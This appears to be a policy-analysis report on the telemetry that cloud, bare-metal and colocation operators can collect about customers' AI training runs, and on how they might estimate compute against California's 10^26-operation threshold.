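These controls bind AWS's employees but may not bind AWS as a company. Redford and Kuan judged that a malicious employee could not put unauthorised code on the hosts. But AWS writes, signs and distributes the hypervisor, and it can replace the running version with almost no effect on the customer's machines. It could presumably write a version that reads memory, if it chose to or if a government forced it to. Redford and Kuan explicitly gave no assurance about later changes, whether voluntary or compelled. According to Wilson, AWS's service terms also contain the restrictions, so AWS would have to change or break that contract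 too.

Nitro protects customer content, but AWS still counts processor time, disk operations and network traffic. Redford and Kuan noted that the protection for stored data does not cover unencrypted disks, which customers can still choose. The Nitro Cards also carry the text that the guest's operating system prints to its console, which AWS makes available to the customer for troubleshooting.

#### Google's memory scanner

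Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection scans from the hypervisor for malicious software inside customers' virtual machines. Peacock's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, published when Google launched a preview, reports that attackers used 86% of the compromised cloud machines in a Google survey to mine cryptocurrency. Because the scanner runs outside the virtual machine, the customer doesn't have to install anything, and an attacker inside the machine will find it hard to switch the scanner off.

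The service scans a machine's memory immediately after the customer creates the machine and then every 30 minutes, without pausing it. According to Google Cloud, the scanner analyses the names of running programs, the processor time each one uses, fingerprints of memory pages, the processor's performance counters and information about the machine code that has run. It compares these with known mining software. It also checks whether anything has tampered with the core of the operating system. At least once a day, the service copies the machine's disks and scans the copies for malware.

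Google could probably recognise much AI training with the same technique. A list of running programs would often include the software that launches training jobs across many servers, and the common training frameworks would leave recognisable fingerprints in memory. Over a 60-day run, the scanner would check each machine about 2,880 times. Google says it analyses only what it needs to detect threats, and it doesn't describe any search for AI workloads. A customer trying to hide its training could rename its programs and rebuild its software to change the fingerprints. Google describes scanning the guest's memory but doesn't mention the GPUs' own memory, which holds most of the model during training.

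Peacock said that customers had to opt into the preview of the scanning service. The service now starts automatically for organisations that pay for the Premium level of Google's Security Command Center, though they can turn it off or choose which projects it covers. An engineer who starts a training run at such an organisation may not have made that choice, since the security department probably did.

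There are also machines that the service can't scan:

- Confidential VMs, because that setting makes the processor encrypt their memory so that the host can't read it
- machines with Arm-based processors
- disks that the customer has encrypted with keys it supplies or manages, although this affects only the disk scan.

The Arm exclusion matters for AI because it means the memory scanner doesn't cover Google's A4X machines, which Google builds for very large AI jobs and which combine NVIDIA's GPUs with NVIDIA's Arm-based processors. The exclusion doesn't apply to Google's H100 machines, which use Intel processors.

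Google sells a version of the service for virtual machines on AWS, but it scans only their disks for malware. The memory scan relies on Google's own hypervisor and can't run on another company's cloud.

What a host can see depends on how the provider built its system, as well as on the type of service it sells. AWS and Google sell much the same service, a virtual machine with GPUs attached and an operating system the customer controls. But Google has a working system for reading guest memory, and AWS has worked hard to avoid having one. If a law required "infrastructure providers" to inspect their customers' workloads, Google would have to extend an existing tool, while AWS would have to undo a central feature of its design.

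### GPU measurements from outside the guest

Google also measures GPU activity more closely from outside than AWS's published list suggests is usual. Google Cloud's *Monitor Compute Engine instances and Slurm clusters* describes metrics for its large GPU machines, and abhijithmp and Ketkar explain which of them Google collects at the infrastructure layer:

| What Google measures | Examples | Software needed in the guest? |
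|---|---|---|
| GPU activity | Each GPU's power in watts, temperature and total busy time, and whether its processing units are in use | No |
| Health | State of the physical server, and the chance that it will degrade in the next five hours | No |
| Network | Bytes sent and received, and traffic within and between groups of servers | No |
| Slow or stuck jobs | Machines that hold up the others, and GPUs that have stopped communicating | Yes, except for detecting slow machines on the A3 Mega type |
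| Productive time | Seconds spent on training steps, and seconds spent on tasks such as loading data | Yes, and the customer must set it up |
| Detailed GPU readings | Figures from NVIDIA's DCGM or Google's Ops Agent | Yes |

The power and network readings would be particularly useful for identifying what kind of job is running. In a large training run, GPUs in different servers have to exchange results at every step, so traffic between groups of servers stays heavy throughout. A cluster that answers users' requests can often divide them among small groups of servers that rarely need to exchange data with each other. Traffic doesn't always distinguish training from answering requests, because a customer can also train many small models side by side. On the A4X series, Google adds readings from the network switches.

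According to abhijithmp and Ketkar, Google runs machine-learning models on some of this telemetry to predict which GPUs are about to fail, and the predictions help scheduling software avoid those machines. Google therefore has an operational reason to collect the data, whether or not any regulator wants it.

Google provides these outside measurements only for machines that the customer has reserved in advance, not for spot machines, which cost less but which Google can take back. A company planning to train a large model would usually reserve its machines, so excluding spot machines matters less for the training runs that a compute threshold is meant to cover. The measurements are also available only for certain machine types, beginning with the A3 Mega.

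Detecting slow and stuck jobs usually depends on CoMMA, a Google library that runs inside the guest. Google Cloud installs CoMMA and turns it on in some of its ready-made images. CoMMA sends a regular "heartbeat" signal, which Google's monitoring uses to check that the job is still running. It also records how long GPUs take to exchange data during training through NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, and which method NCCL uses. A specialist might learn something from these records about how the customer has split its model across GPUs, which power readings could not show.

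Customers can switch CoMMA off, as Google Cloud's *Enable, disable, and configure CoMMA* explains, but they then lose the warnings about stuck jobs and, on most machine types, about slow machines. Google's own labels do not always make clear whether a metric is measured inside or outside the virtual machine. abhijithmp and Ketkar list NCCL telemetry among the "out-of-band" metrics, although CoMMA gathers it inside the guest. To find out whether a customer could switch off a given metric, one has to trace where it is measured rather than rely on its dashboard name.

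### What Google collects from its own chips

Many of Google's TPU readings come from a program inside the virtual machine, even though Google designs the chips and writes the software that runs them. Google Cloud's *Monitor TPUs* calls this program the AI Telemetry Collector. Google includes it in its standard TPU images, where it starts at boot and sends readings to Google's monitoring service without any configuration. A customer that builds its own operating system image has to install the collector itself.

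The readings include the name and version of the training framework, the memory in use, the number of active chips, and how long the chips take to exchange data, broken down by the type and size of the exchange. Google therefore learns automatically which framework a customer is using if the customer starts from the standard image. AWS would learn this about a GPU machine only if the customer sent it a log or some other record.

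Google's utilisation figure for TensorCores, the units that do most of a TPU's arithmetic, comes close to measuring the amount of computing directly. Google calculates it by dividing the operations the TensorCores performed by the operations they could have performed in the same time. With the chip's peak speed and the running time, Google can turn that percentage into a total. For example, if a customer used 4,096 v6e TPUs for 60 days at an average utilisation of 40%, the total would be about 7.8 × 10^24 operations, since each chip can perform up to 918 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The GPU utilisation figure from AWS's agent doesn't allow this calculation.

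### The 4,096-GPU run on virtual machines

Suppose the customer runs its 60-day job on 512 of AWS's virtual machines, each with eight H100s. AWS's control plane shows who rented the machines, what type they are and when each one started and stopped. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the job can perform at most about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the 10^26 threshold in California's law. 8-bit calculations can run twice as fast, but the maximum would still be less than half the threshold.

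By default, AWS would also have 17,280 five-minute readings of each standard metric for each machine. The agent would add more, if the customer installed it:

| | Without an agent | With the CloudWatch agent |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and hours | Known | Known |
| Compute ceiling at 16-bit precision | 2.1 × 10^25 operations | 2.0 × 10^25, if the GPUs were busy 95% of the time |
| Processor, disk and network use | Every five minutes, or every minute | The same |
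| GPU activity | Power use, if AWS offers it for that machine type | Utilisation, memory, power and clock speeds |
| GPU errors | Mostly unknown until the customer reports them | Xid numbers, if the customer adds the script |
| Training or inference | A guess from traffic and perhaps power | A better-informed guess |
| Model design, data and loss | Unknown | Unknown, unless the customer sends logs that include them |

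The agent hardly changes the upper estimate of how much computation the GPUs did, since a GPU that is busy 95% of the time could still have done almost any amount up to its limit. It helps more to show what the machines were doing. Long, steady periods of high power use and nearly full memory on all 4,096 GPUs, with brief pauses whenever the servers save the model, would look much more like one large training run than like a service whose load rises and falls with its users.

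On Google's cloud, the host's view of the GPUs would depend on the machine type, which the customer might choose for other reasons. Google sells eight-GPU H100 machines in two main versions, A3 High and A3 Mega, and A3 Mega has faster networking. If the customer reserved 512 A3 Mega machines, Google would have power and activity readings for every GPU and traffic figures for every machine, even if the customer removed all of Google's software from the guest. With A3 High machines, Google's published metrics collected from outside the guest would not cover the GPUs, and its view of them would again depend on an agent inside the guest.

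## What is left to see when the customer leases whole servers?

When a customer leases a bare-metal server, the operator has no hypervisor underneath the customer's operating system, and it loses several ways of measuring the workload. According to Google Cloud, Google's standard figure for processor use comes from the hypervisor, so it isn't available for bare-metal machines. Oracle also reads processor use from the hypervisor, every three or four minutes, and can do so only for virtual machines, according to Oracle's *Agentless Compute Metrics*. Google's memory scanner needs the hypervisor as well. The customer, however, gains direct access to all of the processor's performance counters on Google's bare-metal machines, according to Google Cloud.

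Heim and colleagues warn that GPU core use, memory use and performance counters are hard to collect on bare metal. Their warning doesn't cover power draw, traffic between servers or, more surprisingly, traffic between the GPUs inside a server. Traffic between those GPUs stays on NVLink, so to measure it the operator would need its own software on the server or management hardware that can read the links.

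The operator still has the management hardware, the network, any storage it supplies and its billing records.

### The baseboard management controller

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is the main source of out-of-band telemetry on a leased server. It has its own processor and normally its own network connection. The BMC keeps running when the customer's operating system crashes, and even when the main processors are off, as long as the server has power. It reads sensors on the main board, power supplies and fans over slow connections that don't carry the customer's data. The operator's management software collects these readings from the BMC, usually through a standard interface called Redfish or an older one called IPMI.

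NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists what an operator can get in this way from the DGX B300, one of NVIDIA's own GPU servers:

- an inventory of the server's devices and storage
- the health of its power supplies, fans, processors and memory modules
- temperature, power and cooling readings
- a log of hardware events
- the power limit of the GPUs.

Some of this information concerns the GPUs directly. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes power-management software that collects power and performance readings through the BMC on servers including the H100 generation. The software can also set separate power limits for the GPUs, processors and memory. From these readings, an operator could see that all eight GPUs in a server had been running near full power for a week. The operator couldn't tell which programs were responsible, because only the operating system keeps a list of them.

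The operator can also use the BMC to restart the server, limit its power and change which disk it starts from. In principle, it could restart a leased server from a disk the operator supplies and read any unencrypted files on the internal drives. This would stop the customer's job, and the customer would notice, so the method might suit an investigation but not routine monitoring.

On many ordinary servers, someone with administrator rights in the operating system can also communicate with the BMC and may be able to change its settings. A customer who leases a whole server could therefore tamper with it before another customer uses it. For the same reason, the operator can rely on BMC readings only if it has blocked the customer's access to the BMC.

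### How AWS manages a server without a hypervisor

AWS blocks that access with its Nitro System hardware, which also runs its virtual machines. One card in each server, the Nitro Controller, normally passes commands such as "start" and "stop" to the hypervisor. A bare-metal server has no hypervisor. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the Controller instead manages the main board through a private connection to the BMC and through a separate device, the Nitro Security Chip.

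The Security Chip controls the reset pins of the main processors and the BMC. When the server starts, the chip keeps both from running until the Controller has checked their firmware, the basic software built into the hardware. While the server is running, the chip prevents the main processors from changing the firmware. It also lets AWS restrict communication between the processors and the BMC.

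The customer therefore controls the main processors and everything that runs on them, but AWS controls the hardware that connects them to the outside world. Network traffic and traffic to AWS's storage pass through Nitro Cards, whether or not the server has a hypervisor. AWS describes the hypervisor as optional and says it doesn't need one to manage or monitor a server.

AWS's control plane periodically polls the Controller for measurements, and the Controller never sends them unprompted. This makes a break-in easier to detect, because any message the Controller initiates is a sign of a fault or an attack. Polling doesn't limit what AWS learns, since the control plane still receives the measurements.

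AWS can count the bytes that a bare-metal customer sends and stores without access to their contents, as it can with a virtual machine. The main thing it loses is probably the hypervisor's measurement of processor time.

### What Oracle measures with and without its agent

Oracle's published metrics for bare-metal servers depend much more on software inside the customer's operating system. Oracle's *High Performance Computing Metrics* lists GPU utilisation, memory use, power and temperature, but these are available only for servers running a plugin for Oracle's monitoring agent. The plugin takes a reading every ten seconds, which would give 518,400 readings of each measure per GPU over 60 days.

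Without the agent, the published list mostly covers faults. Oracle's *Infrastructure Health Metrics* describes a health figure that Oracle supplies automatically, and only for bare-metal servers. The figure counts faults in components such as the processors, memory, management controller and network interface. An operator with only this figure would know that a memory module was failing but not whether the GPUs were doing any work.

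Every minute, Oracle records the bytes and packets of ordinary network traffic that cross each virtual network interface, even without the agent. Its storage service also keeps figures for each disk volume attached to a server, according to Oracle's *Compute Instance Metrics*. If the customer saves copies of its model to one of these volumes, Oracle can count the bytes written. If it saves them only to drives inside the server, the storage service doesn't count those bytes, but the customer could lose its only copy if the server fails.

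Servers in a GPU cluster also use a second, faster network to exchange training results. It uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card move data between the memories of two servers with little work for their processors. Oracle's published byte counts for this network come from the same plugin as its GPU readings. However, Oracle runs the switches, which normally count the traffic on every port, so it could probably measure RDMA traffic without the plugin.

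Customers may also have a practical reason to keep the agent. Other plugins in it set up the RDMA network cards and keep the servers authenticated on the cluster network, according to Oracle's *Enabling GPU metrics with the OCA HPC plugin*. A customer that removed the whole agent to avoid monitoring would need another way to do both.

### What switches can show about a training run

Switch counters are useful because the customer can't turn them off. Google publishes them for its A4X Max GPU machines. According to Google Cloud, each port has a running count of bytes in and out, labeled with the equipment at the other end of the cable and the customer's reservation. Google also records how full the switch's queues become and how often the switch signals other equipment to pause sending.

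A large training run can produce a distinctive pattern in these counts. Suppose the customer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 512 servers for 60 days, and each step covers 16 million tokens. At six operations per weight per token, a step takes about 6.7 × 10^18 operations, or just over four seconds if the H100s average 40% of their peak speed. In the simplest arrangement, each server works on a different part of the batch, and the servers then combine their results, which come to 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. With a common method that passes the data around a ring, every server would send almost twice that amount, about 280 gigabytes, roughly every four seconds throughout the run.

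Customers usually also split the model among GPUs, which changes how much data each GPU sends and where it goes. But the servers still have to exchange data at every step, so the traffic keeps repeating.

How much of this an operator can see depends on how often it reads the counters. With one reading a minute, the bursts would blur into a steady flow of about 4 terabytes per minute from each server, and the operator couldn't measure the length of a training step. It could still see that hundreds of servers were sending nearly equal amounts to each other day and night, with little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues also expected large-scale training to involve little communication with outside networks. A service that answers users' questions needs a connection to those users, but most of its answers are short, so the operator may learn more from the number and timing of messages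 than from their size.

Operators can learn less from switches about small jobs than about large ones. On Google's A4X Max machines, NVLink directly connects 72 GPUs in 18 servers, according to Google Cloud. A job that fits on those 72 GPUs may send almost nothing through the ordinary switches. A 4,096-GPU run would need at least 57 such groups, so it would send a lot of traffic through them.

### Does Google see less on bare metal?

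Google rents out two similar kinds of GPU machine that make a useful comparison. A4X machines use NVIDIA's GB200 chips and are available only as virtual machines. A4X Max machines use the slightly newer GB300 and are available only as bare metal. Google Cloud's list of metrics, which covers both, shows that the bare-metal version reports less, but the missing items aren't the ones that Heim and colleagues' warning would suggest:

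| Published measurement | A4X (virtual) | A4X Max (bare metal) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU power, temperature and total busy time | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the GPU's processing units are in use | Yes | Yes |
| Serious GPU errors, such as memory faults | Yes | Yes |
| Bytes through each switch port | Yes | Yes |
| Bytes sent and received by each machine | Yes | No |
| Traffic within and between groups of servers | Yes | No |
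| Chance that the server will degrade within five hours | Yes | No |
| Time spent on productive training steps, if the customer sets this up | Yes | No |

Google still gets the GPU readings when there is no hypervisor. It doesn't explain how it takes them, but the BMC is a likely route, because NVIDIA's servers report GPU power and performance there. These readings are much cruder than performance counters. For example, the figure for processing units shows only whether they are active, so Google can't use it to work out how many operations they performed.

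Most of the missing items concern the network. Google could probably reconstruct some of them, because the switch labels identify what is connected to each port. Google Cloud says its newer A5X machines, which use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, are also bare metal. They report GPU power and temperature too, but the published switch counters don't cover A5X machines.

Google's own sources conflict on what A4X Max supports. abhijithmp and Ketkar list failure prediction and the detection of slow machines among its features, while Google Cloud's list of metrics does not include A4X Max for either. One of them may be out of date. Either way, these lists are a better guide to what Google offers customers than to everything it measures.

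A customer that wants GB300 chips from Google has to take bare metal, so choosing bare metal is only a weak sign that a customer has something to hide. The customer also has to reserve the machines in advance, so Google knows the size of the cluster before the customer starts work.

Google's older product, Bare Metal Solution, shows customers less by default. Google Cloud's *View Bare Metal Solution metrics* explains that Google measures these servers at the network switch. The customer's standard dashboard shows only network traffic, and figures for processor, memory and disk use require an agent. Google's staff have other sources, including IPMI and equipment log messages, according to Google Cloud's *Monitoring in a Bare Metal Solution environment*.

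### When the operator also runs the scheduler

A cluster of 512 servers needs a scheduler, a program that decides which jobs run on which machines. Two common choices are Slurm, which comes from scientific computing, and Kubernetes, which starts and supervises containers. A customer with bare-metal servers can install either itself. If the operator runs the scheduler instead, it gets much of the information it would have with a managed training service.

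With Kubernetes, the customer describes each job in a file that gives the container image, the command to run, the settings to pass to the program and the number of GPUs. The customer sends this file to the Kubernetes control plane, which stores it, chooses the servers and records when the job starts and stops. In a managed Kubernetes service, the operator runs the control plane, so the operator holds a description much like a SageMaker job request, even though the servers have no hypervisor.

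A Slurm job script specifies the number of servers, the time limit and the commands to run. Slurm can also keep accounting records of who ran each job and how long it ran. An operator that hosts Slurm's central controller may be able to read both the scripts and the records.

CoreWeave combines its bare-metal servers with a managed Kubernetes service and maintains the operating system image. Oracle also offers managed Kubernetes on bare-metal GPU clusters, but says the service's standard health metrics aren't enough to solve problems specific to GPUs or the RDMA network. This gives an operator or its customer a good reason to add more detailed monitoring to each server.

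Google's managed Kubernetes service already has the more detailed monitoring, because Google sets up NVIDIA's DCGM on the GPU machines. DCGM can report what fraction of the time a GPU's matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in training, are active. An operator that collected this figure could estimate how many operations the customer had performed, as Google could with its TPU utilisation figure. Collecting such measurements on bare metal is difficult mainly when the operator has no software on the server, and fairly easy once the customer has accepted an operating system image that includes the monitoring program.

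Health checks give the operator another reason to have software on the server. To test a GPU properly, the operator runs a known calculation and checks the speed and the result. It can't do this while the customer's job is using the GPU, so it must first find out when the GPU is idle. Whenever it stops a machine, Google also writes a report that distinguishes a customer's shutdown from maintenance or a hardware failure. These reports would help Google work out how long each server was available to the customer.

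The term "bare metal" can therefore describe contracts that give the operator quite different views:

| | Server only | Server with the operator's agent | Operator also runs the scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of servers and dates | Known | Known | Known |
| GPU activity | Power, and sometimes a little more, through the BMC | Utilisation, memory use and power | Often the same as with an agent |
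| Separate jobs | A guess from traffic and power | A better guess | Listed with their start and end times |
| Program | Unknown | Usually unknown | Container image or script, and the command |
| Model design and data | Unknown | Unknown unless the customer sends logs | Unknown unless they appear in readable settings, code or logs |

Customers can reduce what the scheduler shows. For example, a customer could submit a single job that reserves all 512 servers and does nothing but wait, then log in and start its training programs by hand. The scheduler would list only one 60-day job with a meaningless name. Engineers sometimes work this way for convenience, so an operator couldn't treat it as evidence of concealment.

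A law that covered all "bare-metal providers" would apply the same rules to a company that knows little beyond a server's power draw and to one that stores the command for every job. It would make more sense to distinguish providers by who runs the scheduler and who maintains the operating system.

### Calculating the compute ceiling

Every operator in the table above knows which servers it leased, to whom and for how long. From this information it can calculate the compute ceiling:

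*compute ceiling = number of accelerators × peak operations per second × seconds available*

At a 16-bit peak of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second each, 4,096 H100s would perform 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 5.184 million seconds, the same total as on virtual machines. The operator can take the number of chips and the time from the lease and the peak speed from NVIDIA's published specifications, so it doesn't need to measure anything on the server.

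The answer depends on the peak speed that the operator assumes. Besides the doubled speed for 8-bit numbers, NVIDIA advertises one that is twice as high again, for calculations in which half the numbers are zero in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. Training rarely uses this feature, called sparsity, but a cautious operator might include it:

| Assumption | Operations per second for each H100 | Total over 60 days |
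|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, average of 40% of peak | 4.0 × 10^14 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit, full speed | 9.9 × 10^14 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit, full speed | 2.0 × 10^15 | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit with sparsity, full speed | 4.0 × 10^15 | 8.4 × 10^25 |

Even the highest figure is below the 10^26 threshold in California's law, so the operator can be sure that the customer didn't cross it on these machines alone. The 40% figure is a more realistic estimate of the work done, because GPUs spend time waiting for data and for each other, but a well-tuned program might exceed it.

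A lease also gives a looser upper limit on how much computing the customer did than a bill for individual jobs would. Heim and colleagues note that providers bill some machines by the second or the hour and others by reservations of days or months. If the customer leased all 512 servers for two months but needed three weeks to get its software working, the lease would still cover all 60 days. BMC power readings could show that the GPUs were mostly idle during those three weeks.

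### One large run or a hundred small ones?

The compute ceiling covers everything the customer did with the servers, while the legal threshold applies to a single model. At 40% of peak speed, the customer could train one model with 70 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 operations. With the same lease and the same total number of operations, it could instead train 100 models with 7 billion weights each, on 2 trillion tokens apiece, using 8.4 × 10^22 operations per model.

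The formula multiplies chips by time and does not account for how the customer divided them, so no refinement of it can separate these cases. The operator would need to know which servers worked together and when.

Switch counters could help if the customer trained the small models side by side. Each model would occupy about five servers, so traffic would stay within about 100 small groups. In the single large run, all 512 servers would have to exchange results, directly or through other servers.

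The counters would help much less if the customer trained the small models one after another, with each using the whole cluster for 14.4 hours. All 512 servers would then exchange data in every run, and the operator would mainly see a pause between runs. A single large run also pauses when a server fails or the engineers change a setting. If the customer submitted each model as a separate job, scheduler records might help the operator tell the two cases apart, although a new job might also continue training the previous model from a saved copy.

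The same problem arises when a customer trains a model partly on one operator's servers, then moves the saved copy to another operator's servers and continues. Each operator's ceiling would be correct for its own machines but too low for the finished model. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that operators estimate the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer that uses a very large cluster for a short time might deserve attention even if its total stayed below the threshold. The customer's 4,096 H100s can perform about 4 × 10^18 operations per second at 16-bit precision.

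An operator can generally use the ceiling to rule out that a customer trained a large model if the customer leased too few chips and the operator knows it had no machines elsewhere. If the customer leased enough chips, the ceiling shows only that it could have trained one.

### How many H100s does it take to reach the threshold?

Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 operations takes 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. At the peak speed used here, 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, it would take only about 38,000, because each H100 would perform about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in that time.

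Their estimate gives the number of days and the 34%, so the difference probably comes from the peak speed. Working backwards from 60,000 chips gives a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second, a figure the paper doesn't give. This is too low for any standard version of the H100 at 16-bit precision. Even the slower version that fits into an ordinary expansion slot has a peak of about 7.6 × 10^14, which would mean about 50,000 chips.

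The implied speed is very close to 6.24 × 10^14, the figure NVIDIA published for the H100's predecessor, the A100, at 16-bit precision with sparsity. Heim and colleagues may have used the wrong line of a specification table. The match could also be a coincidence, and they might instead have allowed for breakdowns or other lost time without mentioning it. To reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, 60,000 H100s would need to average only 22% of the higher peak speed.

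The 4,096-GPU run is well below the threshold on either set of figures. It uses about 1/14 of the chip time needed at the higher peak speed, compared with 1/22 on Heim and colleagues' figures. But an operator that used 60,000 chips as a warning level could miss a customer with 45,000 H100s, even though those chips would pass 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% of peak.

To rule out a run of that size, an operator would need a much lower warning level, because it couldn't assume that the customer's software was inefficient. About 13,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at full 16-bit speed, or about 6,500 at full 8-bit speed. No real training run keeps every chip at full speed for three months, so most customers with between 6,500 and 38,000 chips would stay below the threshold. The operator would need measurements of how heavily the GPUs were used to tell which customers had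 stayed below it.

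## What does a colocation operator know about equipment it does not own?

A colocation operator's contract covers space and power, not servers, so the operator can't calculate a compute ceiling the way a bare-metal operator can. NVIDIA rates its own eight-H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), so the 512 servers needed for the 4,096-GPU run could draw about 5.2 megawatts (MW). The customer might order a large room and 5.5 MW of power. The operator has to know how much power to supply, but not that it feeds H100s.

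More AI hardware is moving into colocation buildings. New signings for European colocation capacity intended for AI more than quadrupled in the first half of 2026, according to CBRE's *European Data Centres Figures Q2 2026* (2026).

### What the customer rents

A small customer may rent a single cabinet, or rack (the frame that holds servers), in a room shared with other companies. A larger one may rent a cage. Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies, describes a cage as a secure area with mesh walls and a door, where customers install cabinets and power circuits. The largest customers rent a closed suite or a whole building.

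Equinix's contract for US federal customers grants a licence to use the space, not a lease. Equinix chooses the exact location, and the customer can enter at any hour. Commercial customers sign a different framework, the Universal Terms, so some details may differ.

In the federal contract, Equinix states that it "does not manage nor monitor Customer's Equipment" and makes the customer solely responsible for monitoring its own network traffic. According to Equinix's *Privacy Statement*, it also doesn't access or process data on equipment that customers control. Equinix has a legal reason to insist on this, because it uses the same point in the contract to establish that it is neither a controller nor a processor of the customer's data under privacy law.

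The wiring makes the statement believable, though. The customer owns the switches between its servers, so it holds the traffic counters that a bare-metal operator could read. It also owns the servers' BMCs and the network that connects them, so it receives the out-of-band telemetry too.

A colocation company can see more of what its customers run by selling them additional services. The product terms listed in Equinix's *IBX Policies* include a managed private cloud and a "Managed AI Factory". A customer that buys one of these presumably lets Equinix run some of the hardware or software, which would make Equinix more like an operator of managed services or leased servers than a landlord.

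### Who holds the locks and cameras?

By default, Equinix controls the doors and uses access cards, biometric readers and security staff to check people against a list the customer keeps in an online portal. But according to Equinix, a customer can ask it to replace its access devices on a cage with the customer's own system. Equinix then keeps only the right to enter in an emergency. It would lose its own record of who opened the cage, but would still monitor the entrances to the building.

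Equinix normally puts a camera inside a private cage, pointing at the door, and records continuously. The customer can pay to move it outside, or ask for more cameras that cover particular rows or cabinets. The standard camera would show people and large equipment going in and out, but it wouldn't necessarily show the servers. Equinix says it bans photography in its buildings to preserve customers' anonymity. Customers with cages can ask for pictures of their own equipment, but an Equinix technician must be present.

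The federal contract gives Equinix several grounds for intervening, most of them physical or financial. If a customer's equipment creates a fire risk or interferes electrically with the building, the customer has at most an hour to stop the problem, offer an acceptable plan or authorise Equinix to act. Otherwise Equinix may suspend services. An optional clause lets it deny access over unpaid bills. Equinix could take a training run offline with these powers, but they don't let it log in to any server.

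If a customer leaves equipment behind for ten days after its order ends and gives no instructions about it, Equinix's contract treats the equipment as abandoned and allows Equinix to sell it. Equinix could then read every label and open every case, but only long after the run had finished.

### What do the operator's own records show?

A colocation operator creates records to bill customers, protect the building and keep the equipment cool. Together they describe the physical installation fairly well:

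| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Space and maximum power | What the customer installed |
| Power meters | Load over time, by circuit or rack if the meters are that fine | Chip model and program |
| Temperature and coolant flow | Heat removed, and whether racks use liquid cooling | Which chips produce the heat |
| Access logs and cameras | Who visited and when | Who uses the servers remotely |
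| Deliveries | When equipment arrived, and roughly how much | The contents, unless labels or paperwork name them |
| Cross-connects | Which networks or other customers the equipment reaches | How much data crosses the link, and what it contains |
| Technicians' work | Sometimes the model and serial number of each server | What the servers are computing |

#### Power and cooling

The operator has a financial reason to enforce a customer's contracted power limit. Verizon, which resells space in Equinix's buildings, gives a customer that exceeds its limit 72 hours to reduce its draw (Verizon, 2024). After that, Verizon may charge twice the normal rate for the excess or suspend the customer's power. Enforcing these terms requires someone to measure the load accurately enough to detect the excess.

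An operator doesn't have to measure each rack's power separately. Under 11:11 Systems' *Colocation Service Terms* (2023), the order sets a single limit in kilowatts for a group of cabinets. An operator could enforce such a limit by measuring only the total, without knowing which cabinets were busy. Where a customer takes two circuits for reliability, as Equinix offers, the operator has to add the readings from both, because servers usually divide their load between them.

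Power draw can help the operator narrow down what equipment is in a room. If the customer put four of its H100 servers in each cabinet, they would fill 128 cabinets, each drawing up to 41 kW, far more than a cabinet of ordinary office servers. Equinix warns investors that high-density equipment may limit how much space it can use in its older data centres, so a customer with dense AI racks would probably have to discuss them with the operator before moving in. How well an operator can infer the type of job from power readings is a separate question.

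Ordinary temperature readings add little to what an operator knows about a customer's equipment. Equinix guarantees an air temperature of 18°C to 27°C, measured three to five feet above the floor and at least a foot from the side where a cabinet draws in cool air. These readings show whether Equinix is delivering air at the right temperature, but they could be the same whether a GPU is idle or running at full speed.

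The operator learns more when racks are liquid-cooled, because somebody has to connect them to the building's water supply or to a heat exchanger. The operator then knows how many racks need liquid and can calculate their heat output from the coolant's flow rate and rise in temperature. Liquid cooling is a good sign of recent AI hardware, but it doesn't show which chip the customer is using.

#### People and deliveries

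Access records show who handles the hardware. EdgeConneX, a data centre company, requires a personal PIN and a biometric reading, and applies entry rules set by the visitor's own organisation. Equinix's contact records can include a customer's consultants and contractors as well as its employees. Repeated visits by a server maker's engineers might suggest that the customer was installing or repairing a large cluster.

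The people who train the model may never appear in these records, because they can work remotely. At Equinix, customers have to order exit readers for a cage as an extra, so the standard system may record when someone entered the cage but not when they left.

Customers schedule shipments through Equinix's portal, so the operator knows the delivery date and has some idea of the volume. A delivery of 512 servers, each the size of a small refrigerator and weighing well over 100 kilograms, would be hard to overlook. The boxes may show the manufacturer's name and a product number, but the operator has no particular reason to record them. If the servers arrive already mounted in racks and under plain covers, the operator might not see a product name at all.

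#### Cables that leave the cage

A cross-connect is a cable or wireless link that leaves the customer's space or joins it to another customer, such as a telecoms carrier. Equinix installs these links, so it knows where both ends are. It doesn't monitor them, and its guarantee covers only the passive material that carries the signal. The same pair of optical fibres can carry 10 or 400 gigabits per second, depending largely on the equipment that the companies attach to each end, so counting cables gives only a rough idea of network capacity.

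Equinix's definition of a cross-connect leaves out the cables that matter most in training, which run between servers in the same cage. These cables never leave the customer's space, so the customer can install thousands of them without ordering a cross-connect. If the customer split its cluster between two cages, the links between the cages would count. A large order for cables between two spaces that the same customer rents would be a fairly strong hint that the servers in both were working on the same job, though the links might also carry backups.

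Equinix also offers links between buildings up to 10 kilometres apart. The operator could learn from orders for these links that a customer's hardware in several buildings forms one system, which separate power meters would not show.

#### Work on request

The operator's most detailed record of the hardware probably comes from its technicians. Through Equinix's Smart Hands service, technicians unpack equipment, label cables, install connections and make inventories at a customer's request. Equinix limits the service to looking at and handling hardware, and excludes application support and access to the customer's data.

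An inventory could list the exact model and serial number of every server, which would fill the largest gap in the operator's other records. With the model, the number of servers and the dates, a colocation operator could calculate the same compute ceiling as a company that leases out the machines. But the operator gets this information only if the customer asks it to do the inventory, and a customer with its own technicians or something to hide can choose not to.

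### A small cage or a whole building

The operator usually has more contact with a customer who rents a small cage than with a larger one. Its guards admit visitors, its cameras cover the aisles, and its technicians may install cables. But it can measure that customer's electricity use only if it has meters on the circuits that supply the cage, because the building's main meter measures the combined use of hundreds of cabinets belonging to different companies.

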